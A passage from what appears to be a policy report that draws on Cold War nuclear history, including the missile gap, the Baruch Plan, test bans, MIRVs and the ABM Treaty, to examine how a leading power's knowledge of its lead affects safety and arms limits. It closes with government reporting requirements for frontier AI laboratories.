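Learning that Germany was behind didn't lead the United States to pause over safety either. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The project's scientists showed that this was unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Teller and others remained worried until after the first test. They suggest that the project put speed ahead of safety partly because the United States didn't know how far Germany had got. That may be true of the early years, but the test went ahead in July 1945, when that uncertainty was gone.

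The United States kept building the bomb after learning that Germany was behind, but this is only weak evidence that a confirmed lead has no effect on caution. Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail, but he was talking about starting the project. By the time anyone in the United States had proof of Germany's failure, the project's huge factories were running or nearly finished, and American soldiers were dying in the Pacific.

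### A monopoly of unknown length

After Hiroshima, everybody knew that the United States was ahead, but American officials didn't know how long the lead would last. Houghton describes a consensus among scientists, soldiers and intelligence agencies that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, which Holloway notes was 20 months after the Soviet government's target date.

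Houghton writes that after the war the United States dismantled the organization that had tracked the German project so well. Analysts in several agencies then based their estimates on guesswork and on the American and German experience, with almost no information from inside the Soviet Union. Those estimates made the danger look distant, so officials saw no urgent need for better intelligence, and the mistake continued.

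The United States built bombs slowly at first, while it was demobilizing, and then faster as relations with the Soviet Union got worse. By 1950 it had 369 nuclear weapons, according to Holloway, and the Soviet Union had a handful. The pace of production seems to have depended more on hostility between the two countries than on the size of the American lead, because it picked up while officials still expected the monopoly to last for years.

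The American nuclear monopoly brought little diplomatic leverage. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped that the bomb would make Stalin more willing to compromise, but he became more stubborn because he feared that concessions would make him look weak and invite further pressure. Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, he sent bombers to Europe that were of the same type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but these aircraft couldn't carry nuclear weapons.

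Holloway sees two larger effects. The bomb gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which it did in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. The bomb also made the Soviet Union more careful about war and less willing to compromise. The United States did not have to make threats to produce either effect, because both governments had the bomb in mind anyway.

### Preventive war and the wasting asset

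The historian Marc Trachtenberg used the phrase "wasting asset" in the title of an article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954. The phrase means an advantage that will soon disappear. A government with such an advantage that thinks war is likely anyway has a reason to fight, or at least force a settlement, before its rival catches up.

Some senior American officers saw preventive war as a realistic option in the early 1950s. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States might start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration quickly disowned the idea. NSC 68, a major strategy paper from that April, had warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, but it also rejected preventive war.

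President Eisenhower took the idea of preventive war seriously in private. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. The next year he told a press conference that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against preventive war.

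There were military reasons too. In May 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan the chiefs approved that December assumed that Western Europe would fall and that the United States and its allies would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, much as they had in the Second World War.

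The United States therefore held back partly because its nuclear lead did not let it disarm the Soviet Union with little harm to itself. A government with a weapon that could do this would be more tempted to use it, and the years of American nuclear monopoly don't show how it would respond.

The best-known calls for preventive war also came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. As long as officials expected the United States to be the only country with the bomb until 1953, they had little reason to hurry. Their mistaken estimates may have kept the late 1940s calmer than accurate ones would have.

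The United States sped up when it learned that its lead was shorter than it had thought. Truman announced in January 1950 that the country would develop the hydrogen bomb, and NSC 68 called for a rapid buildup of both nuclear and conventional forces. The buildup looked unrealistic until the Korean War broke out in June, so the tripling of the defense budget between 1950 and 1953 was due in large part to the war. The American lead was also still very large. The Soviet Union didn't have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December.

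### The Soviet Union as a known laggard

The Soviet bomb project was small until August 1945. On August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee under Lavrenti Beria and turned the project into a crash program. This was an enormous commitment for a country that had just lost millions of people and much of its industry.

Stalin learned from Hiroshima that he was behind, but also that a bomb would work and that the United States was willing to use one. He saw the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union. We can't tell which of these mattered most. In some of the patent-race models, the laggard gives up when the gap is wide and obvious, but Stalin did not. A second atomic power can deter the first, so he had much to gain even from coming second.

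The Soviet project also took great risks with safety. Starting in 1949, its first plutonium plant, in the Urals, dumped highly radioactive waste into the Techa River, which supplied water to villagers downstream. This fits the prediction that trailing states cut precautions, although American plants also released radioactive material.

### A lag that turned out to be a lead

In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union was very secretive about its forces, and without reliable information, Americans feared the worst. Holloway recounts that in 1955 US Air Force analysts forecast a large Soviet lead in bombers. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, which showed that it could send a warhead across the world. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders hoped the United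 States would abandon the race if it thought it was far behind. Instead, the supposed Soviet lead, known as the *missile gap*, led the Americans to build faster.

The belief in a missile gap was only one cause of the American buildup, since Eisenhower had already given long-range missiles top priority in 1955. He doubted that the gap existed. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane covered only part of the Soviet Union, but they showed no sign of a rapidly growing missile force. He kept the flights secret, so he couldn't use the pictures to answer critics such as John F. Kennedy, who made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

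American intelligence agencies disagreed about the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The figures for 1960 below come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961). The later figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), a declassified intelligence estimate.

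| Source and date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

New evidence brought the estimates down. Much of the description of that evidence is still secret, but Holloway credits satellite photographs. Analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet missile bases were most likely to be, and they could now recognize the bases because the bases closely resembled the test ranges. They concluded that the Soviet Union had chosen to build only a few of its cumbersome first missiles while it developed a better one. If the true number was four, as Emery-Xu and colleagues report, even the new estimate was too high.

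The Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, still saw a "serious threat" to American nuclear forces. It lowered its estimate from 200 to about 50 in response to the evidence, but its figure was the highest both times. Holloway thinks bureaucratic interests reinforced the exaggerated fears of the 1950s. In a confidential dispute like this, organizations can agree that their country is ahead and still disagree about whether the lead is safe.

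### What happened to the missile program

Kennedy's new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, learned early that the gap did not exist. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told the broadcaster WGBH that the two men concluded in February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead. McNamara then told reporters so at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House. The May memorandum shows that the intelligence agencies were still reviewing the evidence, so the two men reached their conclusion before the agencies did.

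The missile program kept growing. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and for more capacity to build Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7* (1961), Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep a production base for the Minuteman so that the force could expand quickly. On August 29, several weeks before the September estimate, McNamara sent the armed services a draft of his plans for nuclear forces from 1963 to 1967. The estimate can't have been the reason for the plans, but it didn't stop them.

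In October, Smith's memorandum to General Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, summarized McNamara's requests for the next budget, which included 100 Minuteman missiles in hardened sites, 50 mobile ones, 6 Polaris submarines and 92 missiles for bombers to launch. McNamara said he was avoiding two extremes, a "minimum deterrence" force and a force able to carry out a full first strike. He rejected minimum deterrence because deterrence might fail, and the United States would then need to strike important military targets.

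The Air Force thought McNamara was asking for too little. Its chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, protested in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that cuts to some weapons, substantially below the levels the services had recommended, were "not justified." McNamara's program was modest compared with what LeMay wanted, but it gave up none of the United States' already large lead. In 1962, by Holloway's figures, the United States had 203 ICBMs and 144 missiles on submarines, against 36 and 72 for the Soviet Union. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the American total at over 1,000 by 1965.

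The September estimate put the Soviet Union far behind, but it also gave officials a reason to continue the buildup. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers and could build 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. Because missiles take years to build, this forecast was more relevant to the budget than the size of the Soviet force in 1961.

After the missile gap was disproved, other uncertainties became reasons to build more missiles. A 1963 memorandum published by the National Security Archive proposed 1,200 Minutemen instead of the planned 1,000, partly because of doubts about Nike X, a missile defense system under development. The extra missiles would keep production going while officials reviewed the intelligence the following year. The United States eventually stopped at 1,000.

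Knowing about the lead also made some officials consider a nuclear first strike, though Kennedy never ordered one. According to The American Prospect, military and intelligence leaders briefed him in July 1961 on plans for a preemptive strike. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed that the United States would have a large enough missile advantage in late 1963 for a first strike to succeed. The evidence for the briefing is a record of a single meeting, so it is weak evidence of what anyone intended. Holloway also writes that the Kennedy administration explored a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces while looking for military options over Berlin.

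### Did announcing the lead bring Soviet missiles to Cuba?

On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was far stronger than Soviet boasts implied. The State Department and Kennedy had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* reports that Gilpatric said it would be "an act of self-destruction" for the Soviets to launch an attack that led the United States to use its nuclear forces.

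Gilpatric explained his reasons for the speech in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*. One aim was to influence the Soviet Union over access to Berlin. In June, Khrushchev had given the Western powers a deadline to accept a new status for the city. The speech was also meant for the NATO allies. The administration was pressing its advantage by using its knowledge of the lead for diplomatic gain, even though its purpose was to defend an existing position.

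Seven months later, in May 1962, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The speech might have contributed. He already knew how few ICBMs he had, but the speech showed him that the Americans knew too, so he could no longer rely on bluff. He did have plenty of shorter-range missiles, with 250 to 300 launchers according to the September estimate, most within range of Europe. These missiles could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory.

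Holloway's account supports part of this argument. He accepts that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but thinks the mix of forces sent there suggests a more important aim of improving the Soviet strategic position. He also says that Khrushchev wanted to increase the pressure on the United States after his setbacks over Berlin. The missile imbalance and the defeat over Berlin would have existed without Gilpatric's speech, so its separate effect is hard to identify. The speech matters more if Khrushchev mainly needed to replace a failed bluff than if he mainly wanted to correct the imbalance, because he had that second motive before the speech.

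Scholars also disagree about whether American superiority helped end the Cuban missile crisis. Matthew Kroenig's book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) argues that superiority gives a state an advantage in such confrontations. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, reply that the leaders who had to make nuclear decisions found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. They also say that its advocates leave out the concessions the stronger side made. In 1962, for example, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

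Those concessions are good evidence that superiority didn't let Kennedy dictate terms, but they don't show whether Khrushchev would have withdrawn his missiles if the two sides had been equal. Preble and Ruiz have a stronger case about the limits on what Kennedy could do with the lead, since even a few surviving Soviet weapons could have destroyed American cities.

The United States had at first underestimated its lead over the Soviet Union, which in the longer run responded to its lag by building more missiles. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that American forecasts in the 1960s failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

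### Did the lead make the locks on weapons possible?

In June 1962, less than a year after the United States confirmed its lead in missiles, Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Nobody could arm a locked weapon without a code, which improved safety by making it harder for a rogue soldier, a thief or an allied government to use one.

The lead may have made the decision easier. Commanders worried that locks would slow their response to a surprise attack, and a delay would matter less if the enemy had few missiles. But the idea of locks came from an earlier concern about who controlled the weapons. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with very few American guards to stop anyone from flying off with them. The State Department's *List of Documents* records that on February 21, 1961, seven months before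 the September estimate, Kennedy's science adviser and other officials discussed the "safety and stability of nuclear weapons" with the strategist Albert Wohlstetter. The order also applied to weapons in Europe, where this concern arose, and not to the long-range missiles in which the United States had just discovered its lead.

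## When has the leading power accepted limits on weapons in which it was ahead?

Between 1946 and 1972, American officials debated several limits on nuclear weapons and related technologies in which they believed the United States was ahead. They accepted a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and a treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972, and neither reduced the American lead much. They decided against limits on the hydrogen bomb and on missiles with several warheads. In 1946 they offered to give up the atomic bomb, but on terms that the Soviet Union rejected.

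A leader keeps its lead if both sides freeze their weapons at current levels, but gives it up if it destroys its weapons or stops while its rival continues. Leaders prefer a freeze, but laggards have good reason to refuse one because it stops them from catching up. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic arms that would have preserved its superiority, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, writes that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only once they had caught up.

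### An offer to give up the atomic bomb

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which the great powers could not veto.

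The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its knowledge, but only after the control system was working. President Truman refused any agreement that eliminated American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union couldn't build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. American troops were also leaving Europe quickly. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army.

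The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American atomic monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The order of the steps helps explain why, since the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. If the agreement had collapsed at that point, the United States would have kept its monopoly and known much more about Soviet industry.

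The plan would therefore have preserved the American lead at first and given up most of it at the end. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could make a bomb within 12 months, so the United States would have lost the several years of warning it had in 1946.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). The United States would have taken the early risk, because it would have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification. Stalin then agreed to propose permanent inspection under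 the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Stalin probably didn't want an agreement, whatever the terms. His crash program to build a bomb was already under way, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In December, the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the plan also needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could block. The United States never had to destroy its bombs, so its offer is only weak evidence that a leading power will give up a monopoly.

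### The argument against building the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against the effort.

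The committee's main objection was moral. Its members thought there was no limit to how large a hydrogen bomb could be, and a majority warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. But they also argued that the United States could safely hold back. If the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb and used it, the majority wrote, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a hydrogen bomb. They gave an all-out American project a better than even chance of success within five years, and thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would succeed within ten.

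The majority wanted an unconditional promise never to build the weapon. Two other members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same promise. They thought outsiders could probably detect a test even without inspectors. The committee had also concluded that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, and that many tests might be necessary. A country that kept the promise would therefore have had a good chance of learning that another had broken it.

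In the same report, the committee recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and stepping up work on battlefield atomic weapons, so it wasn't asking the United States to stop competing. If both countries had given up the hydrogen bomb, the United States would have kept its very large lead in atomic bombs.

Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission, wanted to build the weapon. In Atomic Archive's *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he argues that it might be critically useful in both attack and defense, and that the atomic bomb had also seemed uniquely destructive when scientists first imagined it. Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead.

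The committee's argument depended on an estimate of Soviet progress, and such estimates had just proved badly wrong. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Counting from 1949, the Soviet Union needed about six years and the United States three.

Restraint might still have been safe. If American atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack, the United States could have let the Soviet Union build a hydrogen bomb first and then responded. The physicist Herbert York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice was basically correct. We don't know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a joint promise, because the United States never proposed one.

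Oppenheimer changed his mind in 1951, after work by Edward Teller made clear that a hydrogen bomb was possible. He now thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build one, so restraint seemed pointless to him. The new evidence was about the technology and did not show that the American lead had shrunk.

### Would a test ban keep the United States ahead?

In October 1957 Rabi and other scientists suggested to President Eisenhower that the government study a halt to nuclear tests. Eisenhower wanted to know whether a country could test undetected (Goodpaster, 1957, *Memorandum of a Conference With the President*).

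In March 1958, a National Security Council working group expected the United States to be ahead in warheads of nearly every weight by the end of the year, but thought that continued testing would shrink the lead. American designers had almost reached the physical limit on how powerful a heavy warhead could be, so the Soviet Union had more room to improve. If both countries kept testing indefinitely, they would end up with similar weapons.

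Some officials concluded that the United States should stop nuclear testing while it was ahead. Eisenhower's science advisers said in April that a ban would keep the country ahead for at least several years, and that it couldn't keep its lead any other way. A White House paper passed on in *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster* argued that an earlier halt would have left the United States with an even larger advantage.

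Others agreed that the United States was ahead but wanted to keep testing. At an April meeting recorded in Foreign Relations of the United States, Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, said that the two countries had different needs. American submarines, for example, needed longer-range missiles than Soviet ones, and these required lighter warheads. The United States also wanted small nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. A freeze would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up, but also kept the United States from developing weapons its military thought it needed. The working group couldn't agree whether a ban would be a net military advantage.

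The other obstacle was verification. The American detection system could already identify most tests in the air or on the surface, but underground explosions look like earthquakes. The working group wanted about 70 monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union and China, inspectors who could visit suspicious sites, and some rights to fly over both countries. The experts expected 2,500 underground disturbances above a certain size each year, and even with about 45 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, they would have been unable to identify about 300 of them. The CIA's member of the group thought fewer stations would do, because the Soviet Union would not risk a substantial secret program if it had a good chance of being caught.

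Each side preferred to stop testing just after completing its own tests. Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would suspend testing from March 31, 1958, and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. Eisenhower replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity," according to the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States. The American working group had likewise advised against stopping before the United States finished its tests for that year.

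The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons late in 1958, without a treaty, and spent the next three years negotiating over inspections. In 1960 Eisenhower told his advisers that he would do nothing that put the United States at a relative disadvantage, according to the *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in Foreign Relations of the United States. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Burr and Montford (2003) attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure on both sides for more tests.

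The argument for freezing the lead was weaker after those tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) thought that the Soviet Union, which had tested a weapon of about 58 megatons, now had a substantial lead in very powerful weapons and knew more about high-altitude explosions. They opposed a comprehensive ban because they expected that the Soviet Union could test secretly underground while the United States complied.

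### The partial test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. It required no monitoring stations or inspectors on Soviet territory. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the Joint Chiefs fully agreed with the decision to seek it, according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today* (1963). He called American nuclear forces "manifestly superior" and said the treaty would help keep them that way.

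General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, also thought the United States was clearly ahead, but he opposed the treaty. NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* reports that he doubted the country could or would keep its superiority under the treaty. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reports that Teller told senators the ban would interfere with developing missile defenses, which could upset the balance between the two countries.

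The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout from tests, but it did little to preserve the American lead. When China criticized the Soviet Union for signing, the Soviet government replied that it could still test underground and build up its stockpile, as a senator noted in the debate printed in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Both countries continued to test underground and build up their stockpiles. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States overall, mainly by building missiles, which the treaty didn't cover.

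### Refusing to limit multiple warheads

In 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The United States was about to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads. These warheads, known as *MIRVs* (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), could be aimed at different targets.

MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each one it destroys. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker can aim at every enemy missile using only about a third of its own.

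The United States began testing MIRVs, missiles whose warheads can each hit a separate target, in August 1968. The Soviet Union hadn't begun by 1970, according to Anatoly Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington. The Soviets had tested a missile with three warheads, but American officials disagreed about whether these could hit separate targets. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird later testified that he had "never gotten into the semantics" of the question, according to the Stimson Center.

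Gerard Smith, who led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American delegation to the talks, wanted both countries to freeze their missile launchers at current levels and ban MIRVs and missile defenses. The United States had justified MIRVs mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defenses, so a ban on defenses would remove the main reason for having MIRVs.

Smith's agency also warned that the American lead would be temporary and that the Soviet Union might eventually benefit more from MIRVs because its missiles were larger. The agency predicted that by 1978 each of the heaviest Soviet missiles might carry eight warheads. Four hundred of these missiles could then deliver 3,200 warheads against the American Minuteman force, about three for each Minuteman.

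There was little time to agree on a MIRV ban, because satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads its missiles carried. Every successful American test increased the American lead but made a ban harder to verify. Ronald Spiers of the State Department advised in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (March 1970) that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defense would best serve American security.

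President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep MIRVs. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Kissinger saw the extra warheads that MIRVs put on American missiles as a crucial counterweight. Nixon remembered American superiority in the Cuban missile crisis and wanted to restore at least a technological edge. The Joint Chiefs objected that halting tests would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary.

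Nixon forbade Smith to present his plan. In April 1970 the White House instead offered a MIRV ban with on-site inspections, which it knew the Soviet Union would refuse. This let it tell Congress that it had tried. The American offer would have banned testing and deployment but not production, so the United States, which had already done many tests, could have kept making warheads. The Soviet Union replied with a ban on production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up on tests.

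According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Dobrynin recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were smart to suggest banning something only the Americans had. Kieninger is sympathetic to Smith's plan but acknowledges that we don't know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it.

The SALT agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but didn't limit warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 land- and submarine-based missiles and the United States 1,710, but the American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones about 3,700. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger later explained that the American lead in warheads made up for the Soviet lead in missiles.

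The American lead in MIRVs lasted about four years, from the first US deployment until the Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1974. The Soviet Union then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. According to the Historical Office of the US Secretary of Defense, the combination of large Soviet missiles, greater accuracy and MIRVs became a real threat to the Minuteman force.

Kissinger warned Nixon in July 1970 that Soviet MIRVs would make American missiles vulnerable. He understood the long-term danger but still chose the immediate advantage. Yet in December 1974 he said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully." By 1987 he was among those calling for single-warhead missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist*.

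### Accepting a limit on missile defense

Officials also expected the United States to stay ahead in anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American strengths in computing, electronics and precision manufacturing would produce a system far better than any Soviet one, as the historian John Maurer explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, an ABM system with 12 main sites.

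Congress made it hard for the United States to use its lead in missile defense. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of the Safeguard missile defense system, which covered two sites, and the vice president had to break the tie. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that they wouldn't get the other ten sites soon. They then began to support a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to the level of missile defense that Congress would pay for.

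Officials at the State Department and Smith's agency wanted strict limits for a different reason. They thought missile defenses were dangerous because a country might be more willing to strike first if it could block the weakened counterattack. In April 1970 the United States proposed allowing each side only one or two sites, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in principle.

Laird and Packard regretted the offer when it looked as if Congress might fund more sites after all. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. The Soviet Union insisted on equal numbers, and Nixon and Kissinger eventually agreed. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, which they later reduced to one.

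Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States gave up building a large missile defense system but kept much of its technological lead. The treaty allowed research on advanced defenses and some testing, and either side could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at risk. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, saw it as a way to hold back Soviet defenses until the technology and support in Congress improved. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001.

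*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes recent research finding that the American approach to SALT was much more competitive than earlier accounts suggested. The ABM Treaty is an example, because officials who wanted stability and those who wanted an advantage could both support it.

### Why the United States accepted some limits and refused others

| Proposed limit | American view of the lead | Effect on the lead | Verification | Result |
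|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Several years | Freeze it, then surrender most of it | Required inspectors in every country | Soviet Union refused |
| Joint promise not to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Soviet success uncertain within ten years | Freeze the lead in atomic bombs | Tests probably detectable from outside | United States never proposed it |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1958–63 | Ahead in most warheads in 1958, less clearly by 1963 | Freeze it | Required stations and inspectors | No agreement |
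| Partial test ban, 1963 | Nuclear forces clearly superior | Leave most of it alone | Possible from outside | Both accepted |
| MIRV ban, 1969–70 | Several years | Surrender most of it | Possible from outside before testing finished | United States refused |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Potentially large | Give up deployment, keep research | Mostly possible from outside | Both accepted |

The two limits the United States accepted left it free to compete in other ways. After 1963 it could still test underground, and after 1972 it could still add warheads and continue research on missile defense. Smith warned in 1969 that a partial agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels." Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that this happened with MIRVs (missiles carrying several warheads), which kept the competition going even after the ABM Treaty removed their original justification.

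Both of those limits could also be monitored without inspectors on the rival's territory. The same was true of a ban on testing MIRVs, so verification alone doesn't explain the decisions. How much verification officials demanded also depended on whether they wanted the agreement. In 1970, the White House insisted on inspections to make sure the Soviet Union would refuse a MIRV ban. Two years later, Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating on the ABM Treaty because allowing some tests would protect American research.

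Officials did not consistently accept limits when they expected a lead to be short, either. Eisenhower's science advisers wanted a test ban because they thought the American lead would disappear without one. Smith made a similar argument about MIRVs, but Kissinger wanted to use that lead while it lasted. He told senators in 1972 that the American lead in warheads would survive the five-year agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The supporters of missile defense thought their lead could last, but accepted a limit because they couldn't get the money to exploit that lead.

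The trailing power's agreement mattered as much as the leader's. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan and the 1964 freeze, which would have left it behind for years. It accepted the partial test ban and the SALT agreements, which let it keep building the weapons it needed to catch up. The leader may therefore be unable to get a limit that fully protects its margin.

### How far these cases apply elsewhere

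These cases are too few to separate the effects of the lead from those of verification, money and domestic politics. They are also closely connected, since Rabi took part in the debates of both 1949 and 1957, and Nixon's government decided on MIRVs and missile defense in the same negotiations. All involve an American lead over one rival, so they can't show what the Soviet Union would have done with a lead or how a government would respond to several close competitors.

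The choice of cases may also make leading powers look more open to restraint than they usually are. Historians have good records of weapons that officials seriously considered limiting, but for many others, nobody in power proposed a limit. On the other hand, a leading power may forgo a weapon without signing an agreement, and such decisions are easy to overlook.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain kept a 10-to-6 advantage over Japan in battleships. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan an advantage close to home. This gave Japan a reason to accept a smaller battleship fleet, although it later cheated on its naval commitments. The treaty supports the idea that a state that is behind may accept a freeze in one weapon if it gets something valuable elsewhere.

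Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw lessons from the Baruch Plan for controlling other technologies, including AI. The comparison is closest for bargaining problems, such as which side has to give something up first. It is weaker for safety, because most of the danger from nuclear weapons came from their use in war, and a country that built them carefully still threatened its rival. In the AI race models, the leader can cause a disaster by accident, which gives it a reason to slow down even if its rival offers nothing in return.

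## What can confidential laboratory reports tell a government, and what follows if only it knows?

A confidential laboratory report can show a government how capable its own country's unreleased models are, but not how far ahead of a rival's they are.

### What American laboratories report

The United States briefly had a broad reporting requirement. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make companies report on powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had to describe their training plans and share the results of their safety tests with the government. They also had to report who held each model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they protected those weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations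 and computing power. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to collect this information every quarter but never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The test results would have shown officials what a company's current models could do, and the plans and computing power would have given them some idea of the next ones.

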